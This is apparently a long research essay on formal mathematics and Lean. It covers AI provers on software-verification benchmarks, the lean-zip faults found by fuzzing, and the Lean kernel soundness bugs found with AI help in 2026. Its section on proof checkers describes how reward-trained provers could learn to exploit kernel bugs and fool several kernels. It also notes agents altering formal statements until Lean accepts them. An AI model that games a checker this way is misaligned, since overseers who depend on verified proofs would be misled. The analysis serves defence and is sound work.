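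However, transfer has become more plausible since AlphaProof because the training now happens in general-purpose language models. In July 2025, a user named Justin Asher wrote on the Lean community's chat forum that research groups used to generate large amounts of Lean data and train on it with search methods like those that mastered Go. Now, he said, they were teaching language models to write Lean much as people do, with the chance to check each step along the way. Training a general-purpose model with Lean rewards changes the same parameters that the model uses to plan a project or debug a program, whereas gains in a specialized prover mostly stay in that prover.

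ZenML, a software company that collects case studies, describes AxiomProver as learning to split a goal into smaller ones and to backtrack from dead ends. Those skills would be useful almost anywhere. A modest general benefit seems to me a real possibility, though this evidence is too weak to call it likely. Developers could test for it cheaply with the experiment above.

### Mathematics, code and AI research

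On LessWrong, the fund's defender had answered the worry about AI research by calling programming ability the bigger factor.

A theorem can seldom show whether a new way of training a model works. Researchers have to write the code, run the experiment and interpret the result, and a proof assistant can't check most of that. Suppose that mathematical reasoning takes 10% of the time in an AI research project and coding takes 40%. Doing the mathematics ten times faster would shorten the project by 9%, while coding ten times faster would shorten it by 36%. These shares are hypothetical, but faster coding would still save more time unless mathematics takes up far more of the work than it appears to.

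Some theorems could directly help AI development. Most of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication, so a practical method that needed fewer steps would make every model cheaper to train. One of OpenAI's ten results in August was in arithmetic circuit complexity, which studies how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs, but none of the ten was in machine learning.

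The defender's distinction between mathematics and programming has also become less clear. Writing Lean is programming, and the Fermat project was a large software project with thousands of dependencies, a slow build and many contributors who had to agree on definitions. Hong expects much of AI's future work to resemble the Stacks formalization, with agents working in parallel and choosing their own tasks. If so, a company that trains agents on huge formalizations is also training them to run long technical projects, which make up most of AI research.

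But developers can already grade code automatically, without a proof, by running it against tests and rewarding the model when the code passes. Lean gives a more reliable reward than tests do, and it would help most where good tests are hard to write. It probably adds much less for everyday programming, where tests are plentiful.

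## Can AI provers trained on mathematics verify software?

Tests are good enough for much everyday code, but nobody can test a cryptographic library on every possible input. The safety argument for formal mathematics depends on AI provers being able to verify such software, and many of today's provers were trained on theorems. Verifying software by hand is very slow. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of more than 20 person-years for the seL4 kernel.

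### What a program proof involves

Most programs contain loops. This one divides a by b, both whole numbers, using only subtraction:

```
q := 0
r := a
while r ≥ b:
    r := r - b
    q := q + 1
```

At the end, q should be the quotient and r the remainder, so the specification is that a = bq + r and r < b. If a is 17 and b is 5, the pair (q, r) starts at (0, 17) and goes through (1, 12) and (2, 7) to (3, 2). The loop then stops because 2 is less than 5.

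A test checks one run like this. A proof has to cover every run without knowing how many times the loop will repeat. The usual method is to find an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. Here the invariant is a = bq + r, and the proof has four steps:

1. Before the first pass, q is 0 and r is a, so bq + r = a.
2. Each pass preserves the invariant, because b(q + 1) + (r − b) = bq + r.
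3. When the loop stops, r < b. Together with the invariant, this is the specification.
4. The loop does stop, because r falls by b on each pass and never goes below zero. This step needs b to be positive. If b is 0, the program runs forever, so the specification has to exclude that case.

Every step is school algebra, and a tactic such as `grind` could probably prove most of them. The hard part is choosing the invariant. For example, r ≤ a is also true after every pass, but it does not constrain q, so the third step would fail. In a longer program, the invariant might have to describe a half-sorted array or a half-built index.

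Programs also overwrite their data, whereas the objects in a Mathlib theorem never change. If a program copies one array into another and the two overlap in memory, an early write can destroy data that the program hasn't copied yet. A proof that the copy is correct therefore has to rule out the overlap or show that it does no harm.

Many program proofs are long but shallow. A server that handles 20 kinds of message in ten different states has 200 combinations to check, most of them trivial. But proving a short program correct can require deep mathematics. Thakur and colleagues found this with a task about prime Fibonacci numbers. Proving that a program can always find the next one requires proving that there are infinitely many, which nobody has done.

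Finally, a theorem stays proved, but programmers keep changing their code. Revising one function can break proofs in several other files, so someone has to keep repairing the proofs for as long as people use the software.

### Early scores, and why Lean lagged

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) contains 189 small programming tasks in Lean, each with a prose description, code, a specification and tests. In one, the program must remove the item at position k from an array. The precondition, which the input must meet, is that position k exists. The postcondition, which the output must meet, is that the result is one item shorter, everything before position k is unchanged, and everything after it has moved one place to the left.

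When VERINA came out in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but completed only 4.9% of the proofs in a single attempt. The best specialized theorem prover completed 11.2%. Letting a model revise its proof up to 64 times in response to Lean's error messages raised the best score to 20.1%.

A few months later, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) compared Lean with Dafny and Verus, two languages designed for verified programs. "Vericoding" is the researchers' name for having an AI system write both code and proof from a formal specification. Programmers who use Dafny or Verus mainly supply hints, such as loop invariants, and an SMT solver automatically searches for proofs of the logical and arithmetic statements. In Lean, the person or AI system writing the proof usually has to spell out more of it. The researchers worked at the Beneficial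 AI Foundation and MIT, and included Max Tegmark, who had argued for provably safe systems in 2023.

Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications, more than half of them in Lean. They gave nine general-purpose models five attempts on most tasks, with error messages between attempts. The table shows how many tasks at least one model solved.

| Tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, apart from 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications | 82% | 44% | 27% |
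| Tasks from VERINA | 87% | 47% | 25% |
| Tasks from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises | 93% | 26% | 8% |

Bursuc and colleagues think Lean lagged mainly because models had learned Lean from mathematics and had seen little program verification. If so, practice on theorems wasn't enough preparation for software. But the comparison can't separate this from other causes. Dafny's SMT solver does part of the work, and the models received feedback from Lean only a few times per task, while a person writing Lean gets it constantly.

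The tasks also varied. AI systems had translated many of them from one language to another. The researchers inspected a sample of the successes and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues argue that scores from earlier benchmarks aren't directly comparable across languages, and they offer 77 classical algorithms with identical requirements in all three languages.

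### Harmonic's 96.8%

Proof scores on VERINA rose rapidly. In December 2025, Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reported a score of 96.8% for Aristotle, the company's prover. Harmonic had long expected an AI system with outstanding mathematical ability to do well in software too.

The figure combines 160 specifications that Aristotle proved, or 85% of the 189, with 23 that it disproved. Counting the disproofs is reasonable, because no prover could have proved those statements and each disproof exposes a real fault. In one task, a program picks the most frequent numbers in a list, and the specification handles ties badly. Aristotle disproved it with the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, in which 4 and 1 both appear twice.

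However, Aristotle had an easier task than writing verified software, because Harmonic gave it both the code and the specification and it only had to determine whether the code met the specification. Shanker (2025) described the result as covering the verification part of the benchmark when he announced it to Lean users in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), of Aarhus University, provide an independent check in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. They ran several systems on the 183 VERINA tasks they considered sound, again giving the systems the code and specification.

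| System | What it is | Tasks proved, out of 183 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Code with extra tools for search and planning | 159 |
| Claude Code | General-purpose coding agent with Lean tools | 136 |
| Aristotle | Harmonic's prover | 132 |
| Kimina-Prover | Language model trained to write whole proofs | 34 |
| `grind` | Lean's built-in tactic | 33 |

Aristotle proved 72% here, well below Harmonic's figure. The two tests may have used different versions of VERINA or of Aristotle. The Aarhus group found only six faulty tasks, whereas Aristotle had disproved 23, which suggests that VERINA's developers had already corrected some of them.

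Kimina-Prover was the best open model of its kind on a standard set of competition problems, yet its score here was barely higher than that of a tactic included with Lean. It had one attempt and no feedback, while the Claude agents had three attempts and could read Lean's error messages. Sosso and colleagues attribute most of the agents' advantage to that feedback. Access to Lean during the work, and the ability to use it well, seem to have mattered more than specialized training in proofs. Aristotle complicates this conclusion because it was built for mathematics and did about as well as Claude Code.

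Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (May 2026) claimed that the company's prover scored 100% on VERINA, and said the benchmark's authors had confirmed the result. The same post dismisses the idea that a model trained to prove theorems automatically reasons well about everything else.

### What remained of CLEVER

CLEVER has 161 tasks, also from HumanEval, and covers more of the work of producing verified software. The AI system reads a prose description, writes a formal specification, and proves that this specification is equivalent to a hidden one that a person wrote. It then writes the program and proves that it meets the hidden specification. In 2025, the best systems completed one of the 161 tasks.

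When Sosso and colleagues tried again with newer agents, they concluded that 80 of the 161 hidden specifications were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. Under the original scoring, the best agent completed only 59 tasks. When allowed to use its own specifications, Claude Code completed 151 of the 157 tasks that were possible. The agents judged whether those specifications matched the prose, though the researchers inspected Claude's work for errors. Even allowing for some mistakes in those judgments, current agents can verify most programs the size of a single exercise.

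### From single functions to whole repositories

Real software has many functions that depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), from the same Berkeley group as VERINA, rebuilds parts of 43 real code repositories in Lean, 30 from Python projects and 13 from projects in verification languages, with 2,705 specifications in total. In the main test, the agent has 90 minutes to write all the code and proofs.

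The strongest agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting, finished 27 of the 43 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight, and ten repositories were not finished by any agent tested. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but Ye and colleagues give credit only for a complete repository, because each unproved specification might hide a bug.

An average repository in Vero has about 63 specifications. If an agent had an independent 87.3% chance of proving each one, it would finish such a repository only once in about 5,000 attempts. GPT-5.5 did much better because its failures clustered in the hard repositories, where several unproved specifications often relied on the same missing invariant. More attempts at each specification wouldn't help much in those cases, because the agent has to find the general statement needed to prove them all.

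The finished repositories look more like Mathlib than you would expect if software proofs were long and shallow. In a typical repository, helper lemmas written by the agent made up more than 70% of the lines of proof, and nearly all of the agents reused a lemma for at least two specifications. Agents also failed more often on specifications that needed deep chains of lemmas. When GPT-5.5 had needed no helper lemma, the other runs that wrote their own code proved the same specification 84% of the time. When it had needed a chain of four or more, they succeeded only 51% of the time. Building a good library of lemmas is also a skill in mathematics, so mathematical training could plausibly help, but Vero doesn't test that directly.

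In five cases, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. They proved all 250 specifications when they could do this, and only 201 when they had to use the original code. The new programs were correct, but the specifications, like the one for sorting, set no limit on running time, so a program could be proved correct and still be too slow to use.

Vero leaves out most concurrent software, in which several processes run at once, and doesn't test whether agents can repair proofs after the code changes. Scores on two other tests of realistic software vary widely:

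- *VeriSoftBench* takes 500 proof tasks from existing Lean verification projects. According to *VeriSoftBench* (2026), provers had only modest success in February, and did worst when a proof depended on long chains of definitions in other files. In May, Logical Intelligence claimed 94% for Aleph on 100 of these tasks, against 69% for Aristotle.
- Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *FVSpec*, collected 7,413 tests from real Python projects, each of which checks a general rule on many inputs. Their AI pipeline turned 35% of them into Lean specifications, 9,415 in all. To translate a test, the pipeline had to model Python's behaviour in Lean and work out which rule the programmer had in mind.

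GitHub has tried removing people from almost the whole process. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study a codebase, write specifications and prove them in Lean. On three real projects, the agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. The number of theorems isn't very informative, because the agents chose what to prove. The bugs are better evidence that the work was useful.

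### Lean's tools for software and their backers

A programmer who wants to verify the division loop in Lean can use `mvcgen`, the Lean FRO's tactic for generating the statements to prove. Given the invariant, it produces statements much like the steps above. In the vericoding experiment, models solved only 7.6% of the tasks in this style, but `mvcgen` was new at the time and their training data contained few examples of it.

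De Moura lists four other projects in *The State of Lean*, and names backers for only one of them, CSLib.

| Tool | What it does | Who supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `mvcgen` | Breaks a claim about a program into smaller statements to prove | The Lean FRO, and so its donors |
| CSLib | Collects formalized computer science, including algorithms, data structures and methods for reasoning about code | Amazon Web Services, Google DeepMind, the University of Southern Denmark and Stanford's Centaur centre |
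| Velvet | Verifies programs with loops and changing variables | No backer named |
| Aeneas | Translates Rust programs into Lean so that people can prove things about them | No backer named |
| Strata | Provides one platform for describing the syntax and meaning of programming languages | No backer named |

Aeneas avoids much of the trouble with memory. Rust's compiler already restricts which parts of a program can change a piece of data at any moment, so Aeneas can translate much Rust code into ordinary Lean functions that don't overwrite data.

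CSLib, which began in 2025, is the closest equivalent to Mathlib for computer science. Its listed backers are Amazon, Google DeepMind and two university groups, and none of the mathematics donors is among them. Its plans include training datasets for AI systems, which could improve the two companies' own models.

The donors' money still reaches Velvet and Aeneas indirectly. The Lean FRO is building SymM, a framework for fast proof automation. `mvcgen` and Velvet already use it, and Aeneas will too, according to the FRO's roadmap. Foundation grants to the FRO for helping mathematicians therefore also support software verification, and Amazon's gift to the FRO also helps mathematicians.

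### lean-zip, a proved program with two faults

AI systems can now write software much faster than anyone can verify it. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux system, but nobody had proved it correct.

In a Lean FRO experiment aimed at closing that gap, Kim Morrison had a general-purpose AI system convert zlib, a widely used C compression library, into Lean. The Lean version, lean-zip, passed zlib's test suite, and the AI system then proved it correct. The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, returns the original.

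This theorem alone would hold for a "compressor" and decompressor that both left the data unchanged. lean-zip has further proofs about the compressed format, and its test results show that it compresses data. The theorem has a size limit, so De Moura (2026) overstated the result when he said in *Lean*, a talk in March, that the proof covered "every possible input".

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher who blogs as kirancodes then attacked lean-zip. The researcher gave the code to a Claude agent, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know it was verified. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the code more than 105 million times. Memory errors have troubled C versions of zlib for decades,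 but the fuzzers found none in lean-zip's own code. The two faults they found were outside what the proofs covered.

The first fault is in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed the program. The ordinary `unzip` program makes this check. The AI system had written no specification for this part of lean-zip and proved nothing about it.

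The second is in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, and the addition could wrap round, as 200 + 100 becomes 44 in 8-bit arithmetic. If a file's stated size was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and let the program write file data past the end. Attackers often exploit this kind of overflow to take control of a machine.

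The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to at least 11 April 2026, and a fix was pending when kirancodes wrote about it. Every proof about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime works, so no theorem about lean-zip could have exposed the fault. `bv_decide` is designed to catch this sort of arithmetic error, but the runtime is written in C++, and nobody had verified it.

If the archive reader had checked the claimed size, both attacks would have failed, although the runtime would still have been vulnerable through other programs. A similar pattern appeared in CompCert, a verified C compiler, where testers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimizations.

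### Money for mathematics and secure infrastructure

As with the mathematical provers, the donors' main contribution has been their support for Lean, which lean-zip and all the Lean benchmarks depend on. Their grants for provers and datasets have contributed much less so far. Amazon partly funded Vero, and the US National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA supported the group behind *VeriSoftBench*. The Ethereum Foundation paid for part of the Aarhus audit. Most of the strongest agents in these tests run on general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

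Numina, which won an XTX prize for mathematical AI, built the agent that did best in the Aarhus test, but that agent runs on Claude Code. Kimina-Prover, Numina's system specialized for proofs, solved only about a fifth as many tasks.

Verified software already protects systems that many people depend on. According to ClawdBytes' *When AI writes the software who verifies it* (2026), a summary of de Moura's essay, Amazon has used Lean to verify Cedar, which decides who may do what in an online service, and Microsoft is using it to verify SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. Such verification matters more as AI systems get better at finding security holes.

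The most direct link between the two sets of funders is Signal Shot, a public effort to verify the Signal messaging protocol and the Rust code that implements it. Its three partners are Signal, the Lean FRO, and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation (Lean FRO 2026, slides). The project combines Aeneas, Mathlib, CSLib, `grind` and AI provers, so it uses mathematics that volunteers formalized for its own sake alongside tools that companies support. If it succeeds, the proofs will cover the protocol and its code, but an attacker who controls someone's phone could still read the messages on the screen.

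## Can a proof checker withstand an AI that exploits its bugs?

A proof about a program can be trusted only as far as the kernel that accepted it. Lean's kernel very reliably catches honest mistakes, which is what mathematicians have long needed. Verification-based safety also needs a kernel that resists deliberate attempts to fool it. If graphics processors and drones ran only programs with valid proofs, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, anyone with a dangerous program would gain from finding a soundness bug. An AI prover whose only goal was to get its proofs accepted would gain too, and it could search for much longer than a person.

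### Honest mistakes and deliberate searches

An honest mistake in a proof triggers a soundness bug only if it happens to fall exactly where the kernel leaves out a check. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper about a Lean kernel written in Lean, describes such bugs as rare. They are mostly in code that developers tested too little because they hadn't thought of the error. Mathematicians are unlikely to come across these cases either, but an adversary would look there first.

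Training can unintentionally teach a prover to exploit bugs in its proof checker. If a model is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof, learning to exploit one soundness bug could let it "prove" every problem in its training set, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a developer trains a prover on 80 million statements, the number Google DeepMind used for AlphaProof, and the prover makes 100 attempts at each. A trick that appears once in a billion attempts would appear about eight times, and training would reinforce it each time.

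Developers can lower this risk by restricting what a prover may write. This would block many of the bugs found in 2026, since a prover could reach most of them only by running its own code inside Lean or by building unusual input for the kernel. In February 2026, one Lean user said they knew of no language model that had cheated on a benchmark this way, but thought training with direct feedback from Lean might eventually produce one.

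### The bugs of 2026

In March, AI agents found proofs of falsehood in Rocq, one of the older proof assistants, but not in Lean's official kernel. A failed search is weak evidence that a kernel is sound, because the next model may be better at searching.

On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean while Lean processes a file. Such code could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways, so the developers didn't think the bug gave attackers anything new. Comparator, Lean's recommended tool for judging untrusted proofs, checks a proof out of reach of such code, so the bug didn't affect it.

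The next bug did get past comparator. It came to light through the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry` and depended on no axioms.

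Kumar wasn't trying to fool anyone for long. According to the LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he used the stunt to help launch his company, which uses Candle, a verified proof checker he co-wrote. Everyone who reviewed the disproof, including Anthropic's Claude, could see that it was a cheat.

Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof, and reported the bug. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the discussion site Tildes, quotes much of the developers' account. The developers proposed a fix within an hour, and the release containing it has the same date as the report (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). The bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. When the kernel processed certain nested data types, it dropped some parts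 of the definition before checking them.

In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, the security researcher Jonathan Brossard (2026) warned that the consequences went well beyond mathematics. Governments certify security products under a standard whose top level requires mathematical proof that a product matches its specification, and he said anyone who had used Lean for such a certificate would have to recheck the proofs with a patched kernel. He named no certificate that relied on Lean, and he was wrong that no stable release contained the fix, since Lean 4.32.2 had come out five days earlier. But he fairly complained that Lean had no private channel for reporting security faults, so attackers could learn of a bug as soon as the developers did.

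The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists 12 changes to the kernel. Five fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth may fix another. One of the newly listed bugs also affected people who used comparator with Lean's kernel alone.

In September, Lean's developers fixed three more routes to a proof of `False`, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026):

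- The kernel remembered its answers to earlier questions in a way that could change its answers to later ones. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this.
- The kernel sometimes failed to reject a term when it couldn't work out what kind of thing the term was. Nanoda, the main independent kernel, accepted the resulting bogus proof too.
- A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow, which let an attacker corrupt the official kernel's memory on a machine with at least 18 GB free. Kernels that don't use the runtime were safe.

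The third fault resembles the overflow in Lean's runtime that fuzzing had exposed through lean-zip. All three faults required deliberately crafted input, so they posed little danger to people checking only their own work.

The company Trail of Bits found a different kind of fault while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. For one extreme input to a function that extracts part of a text, the function's logical definition gave an empty piece, while the compiled code gave the whole text. Lean can use compiled code in a proof to speed up a calculation, so the two answers together produced a contradiction. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report, but took five days to remove the disagreement between the definition and the compiled code.

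The extra axiom that exposes the trick amounts to assuming that Lean's compiler is correct, and some legitimate proofs use it too. According to the Lean Language Reference, the `bv_decide` tactic relies on compiled code in this way, and comparator can't check such proofs because it has no access to the compiler. This is a gap for safety work because `bv_decide` is among Lean's best tools for verifying low-level software. The manual describes the tactic's use of compiled code as generally trustworthy, but advises people who need outside checking to avoid such proofs.

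### Lean's defences

The oldest defence is the kernel's small size. A few people can review 8,000 lines, but those lines include the rules for inductive types, such as lists and trees, where the Collatz bug occurred. After the Collatz episode, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Isabelle and many other proof assistants had also had soundness bugs. Isabelle's kernel has no special rules for inductive types. Separate code constructs them from simpler logic and the kernel checks the construction, so a mistake in that code should produce an error, not a false theorem. Lean's design makes definitions more convenient but requires users to trust more code.

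Lean can also export a finished proof, so another program can check it without running the author's code. Comparator builds on this:

1. A person writes the statement to prove in a file that the prover can't change.
2. Comparator builds the prover's proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep hostile code away from the rest of the computer.
3. Comparator exports the proof and, outside the sandbox, confirms that it proves exactly the statement in the trusted file.
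4. Lean's kernel checks the exported proof, and so does nanoda if the user has switched it on.

Users also have to trust the sandbox. According to comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, the sandboxing software has a known weakness that users must work around until they have a newer version of Linux. The person who writes the trusted statement can make a mistake too, and no kernel would detect it.

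The table shows how far each level of checking would have gone in 2026.

| Level of checking | A fault it would have exposed | A fault it would have missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of axioms | The mismatch in compiled code that Trail of Bits found | The Collatz bug |
| Comparator with Lean's kernel | The bug Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol | The Collatz bug |
| Comparator with Lean's kernel and an up-to-date nanoda | The Collatz bug | The bug OpenAI found in both kernels |

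Some projects already routinely use the strictest of these. For example, Reservoir's *lean eval* describes a benchmark in which both comparator and nanoda check the submitted proofs.

Nanoda, written in Rust by Chris Bailey, is one of a growing number of alternative kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public contest on Lean's website, tests whether they accept valid proofs and reject invalid ones. It had five checkers in February 2026 and 36 entries by late November, though some entries are versions of the same program. One is written in COBOL and another in TeX, the typesetting language.

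Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs, even though anyone can download most of the tests and run them in advance. Nanoda and the official kernel rejected all 97, which is good evidence that they no longer have the faults the tests cover. However, the arena can't test for a fault that nobody has found yet.

The arena also shows that rechecking can be fast. The official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, nanoda 16, and nano-lean, the fastest entry, only about one. But a faster kernel isn't necessarily safer. Storing earlier results is a common way to speed up a checker, and it caused one of the bugs OpenAI found.

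Until recently, Lean's manual recommended comparator only for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. To make rechecking routine, the Lean FRO plans to distribute comparator with Lean by the end of February 2027 and add a command, `lake check`, that exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel. Users will be able to choose another kernel or use `--paranoid` to run every kernel that comes with Lean.

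The same roadmap includes a mode that builds a project without the official kernel's check and leaves all the checking to `lake check`. The FRO hopes this will make it clearer what a successful build guarantees. But people who build in that mode and forget to run `lake check` could wrongly assume their proofs have been checked.

### Why a second kernel helps less than it seems to

If Lean's kernel and nanoda each wrongly accept one bad proof in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, only one bad proof in a million will pass both. That protects an honest author well. But a prover that submits a million bad proofs can still expect one to pass, and a prover that looks for faults in the checkers could get one through in far fewer attempts.

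Kumar's disproof fooled two independently written kernels by exploiting a different bug in each. It contained an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. Bailey's nanoda had an unrelated bug until shortly before Kumar published, and that older version wrongly accepted the same expression.

Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before Gopinathan reported Lean's, so users with the latest version were safe. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested instead that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available. If he is right, each new generation of models may expose faults in several kernels at around the same time.

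The bug that OpenAI found in both kernels shows a second way for independence to fail, because one bogus proof passed both without combining two tricks. Lean4lean, the kernel from the 2024 paper, seems not to have had that bug. But the Collatz bug affected it, because its developers had ported the faulty part from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that, for this reason, lean4lean isn't really independent.

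An adversary calls for a different calculation. Let p be the chance that a kernel contains a fault that the adversary can find, and c the chance that every kernel shares such a fault. In the worst case, where the adversary can combine separate faults in one proof, the chance of fooling n kernels is c + (1 − c)pⁿ. If p is 20% and c is 2%, the chance of fooling one kernel is about 22%, falling to about 6% for two, 3% for three and 2% for five. The values of p and c are invented, but the results suggest that a third kernel is worth adding, while a twentieth would add little unless its developers worked from a different design, because the shared faults would remain.

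A kernel proven correct would prevent many of these faults. Kumar's company already relies on such a checker, Candle, and the lean4lean project is working on proofs about Lean's type system. A verified kernel would still depend on the software beneath it, and one written in Lean would run on the same runtime whose counter overflowed.

### When a late correction is too late

Lean's users can always recheck an old proof. Once the developers had fixed the kernel, it rejected Kumar's disproof, and it should also reject every other proof that relied on the same bug. Mathematicians can tolerate such bugs because, although a false theorem might waste a year of someone's work, the damage stops when a patched kernel rejects it.

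A safety check often has to be right the first time. If a drone's takeoff or a new AI system's connection to the internet depends on a proof, learning three days later that the proof was false may not help. A proof-checking system used this way would need several up-to-date kernels, limits on what untrusted provers can submit, and perhaps a delay before anyone acts on a new proof. These measures are familiar, but each takes time or makes the system less convenient to use.

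Kumar's choice of a famous problem also mattered. Experts are suspicious when someone claims to have settled the Collatz conjecture, so they check the proof closely. A false lemma somewhere in a proof about a power grid would attract much less attention, and nobody will read every line of a proof as long as Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A LessWrong post about Kumar's stunt predicts that within a year a false Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems. Someone called Thomas is taking the other side.

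De Moura wrote under the Collatz bug report that such attacks are "going to keep happening" and that AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel bugs. The same skill helps defenders, as OpenAI's three reports show, provided that whoever finds a bug first reports it. The Lean FRO therefore plans to work with AI research teams that have early access to the next generation of models. It will also keep adding internal checks to the official kernel and support the development of new kernels.

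### Who pays for the checking

Philanthropy pays for much of the basic work through the Lean FRO, which maintains the official kernel and supported Bailey's early work on nanoda. Amazon also pays for some of it, because it employs de Moura, who fixed the Collatz bug. OpenAI and Trail of Bits found faults during their own work. None of the published grants to the Lean FRO is specifically for security, and trust is only one of eight headings in its latest roadmap. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the donors' money goes to this work, but it is probably a small part.

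Funding to harden proof checkers may still be the part of the philanthropy closest to safety. A larger Mathlib helps safety only if skill in mathematics carries over to proofs about real systems, whereas every version of verification-based safety needs a checker that an AI can't fool. Funding for software verification, such as the York project on reactive programs, is the main rival because it comes closer to the systems people want to make safe. But a proof about a robot's controller is of little use if the robot's maker can't trust the checker, and a hardened kernel protects everyone who uses Lean.

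Hardening the checker also helps developers of AI provers, who need a training reward that their models can't obtain by cheating. This probably improves capabilities only modestly, because most failed proofs fail for ordinary reasons and the kernel already rejects them. A donor who cared mainly about safety could fund verified kernels, new kernels with different designs, or bounties for privately reported soundness bugs.

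## Who checks that a formal statement says what was meant?

Even a kernel with no soundness bugs can't check whether a formal statement expresses what people meant. An error in the statement is easy to miss because the file still compiles and several kernels accept the proof, even though the theorem is about something else.

### A maximum function that adds

Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the larger of two natural numbers, and specifies that the result must be at least as large as both inputs. In Lean:

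```
def AtLeastBoth (f : Nat → Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ a b : Nat, a ≤ f a b ∧ b ≤ f a b

theorem add_atLeastBoth : AtLeastBoth (fun a b => a + b) :=
  fun a b => ⟨Nat.le_add_right a b, Nat.le_add_left b a⟩
```

The theorem proves that addition meets this specification, so the "maximum" of 3 and 5 can be 8. The kernel is right to accept the proof, because natural numbers are never negative and adding one can't make the total smaller. The proof would fail for integers, since −1 + 5 is 4, which is less than 5, so the same wording is looser for natural numbers than for integers.

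The specification also needs to require that the result is one of the inputs:

```
def IsMaximum (f : Nat → Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ a b : Nat, a ≤ f a b ∧ b ≤ f a b ∧ (f a b = a ∨ f a b = b)
```

Addition now fails on 3 and 5, because 8 is neither of them. Only one function passes. If a ≤ b, the result must be a or b, and it can be a only if b ≤ a, in which case a = b. The author could prove this uniqueness in Lean as a test of the specification. But the test works only when there is a single right answer, and most specifications deliberately leave the programmer some freedom.

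A specification can also be too strict. For example, no function can return a result that is strictly larger than both inputs and equal to one of them. People usually notice this kind of mistake when the proof fails. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because no input satisfies them, so any claim about such inputs is provable.

### How AI systems translate mathematics into Lean

In the simplest form of autoformalization, a language model reads a sentence of mathematics and writes a Lean statement in one attempt, with `sorry` in place of the proof. More elaborate systems work as agents. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) built one around OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Beyond Compilation*. The model can look up definitions in Mathlib, run its statement through Lean and read the error messages, and request a draft from Herald, a smaller model trained to write Lean statements.

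The researchers switched these tools on and off for 227 statements from four university textbooks. Lean's error messages made by far the biggest difference. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and AI judges accepted 45 of them as faithful. With only the error messages, it wrote 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127. The number of statements the judges accepted almost tripled, but the number that compiled and were rejected by the judges rose from 9 to 76. When Lean rejects a statement, the agent keeps changing it until Lean accepts it, and a change can alter the meaning.

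Long runs are a warning sign. When the agent had Lean's error messages, the judges accepted 83% of the translations it finished in one or two steps and 12% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably account for part of the difference.

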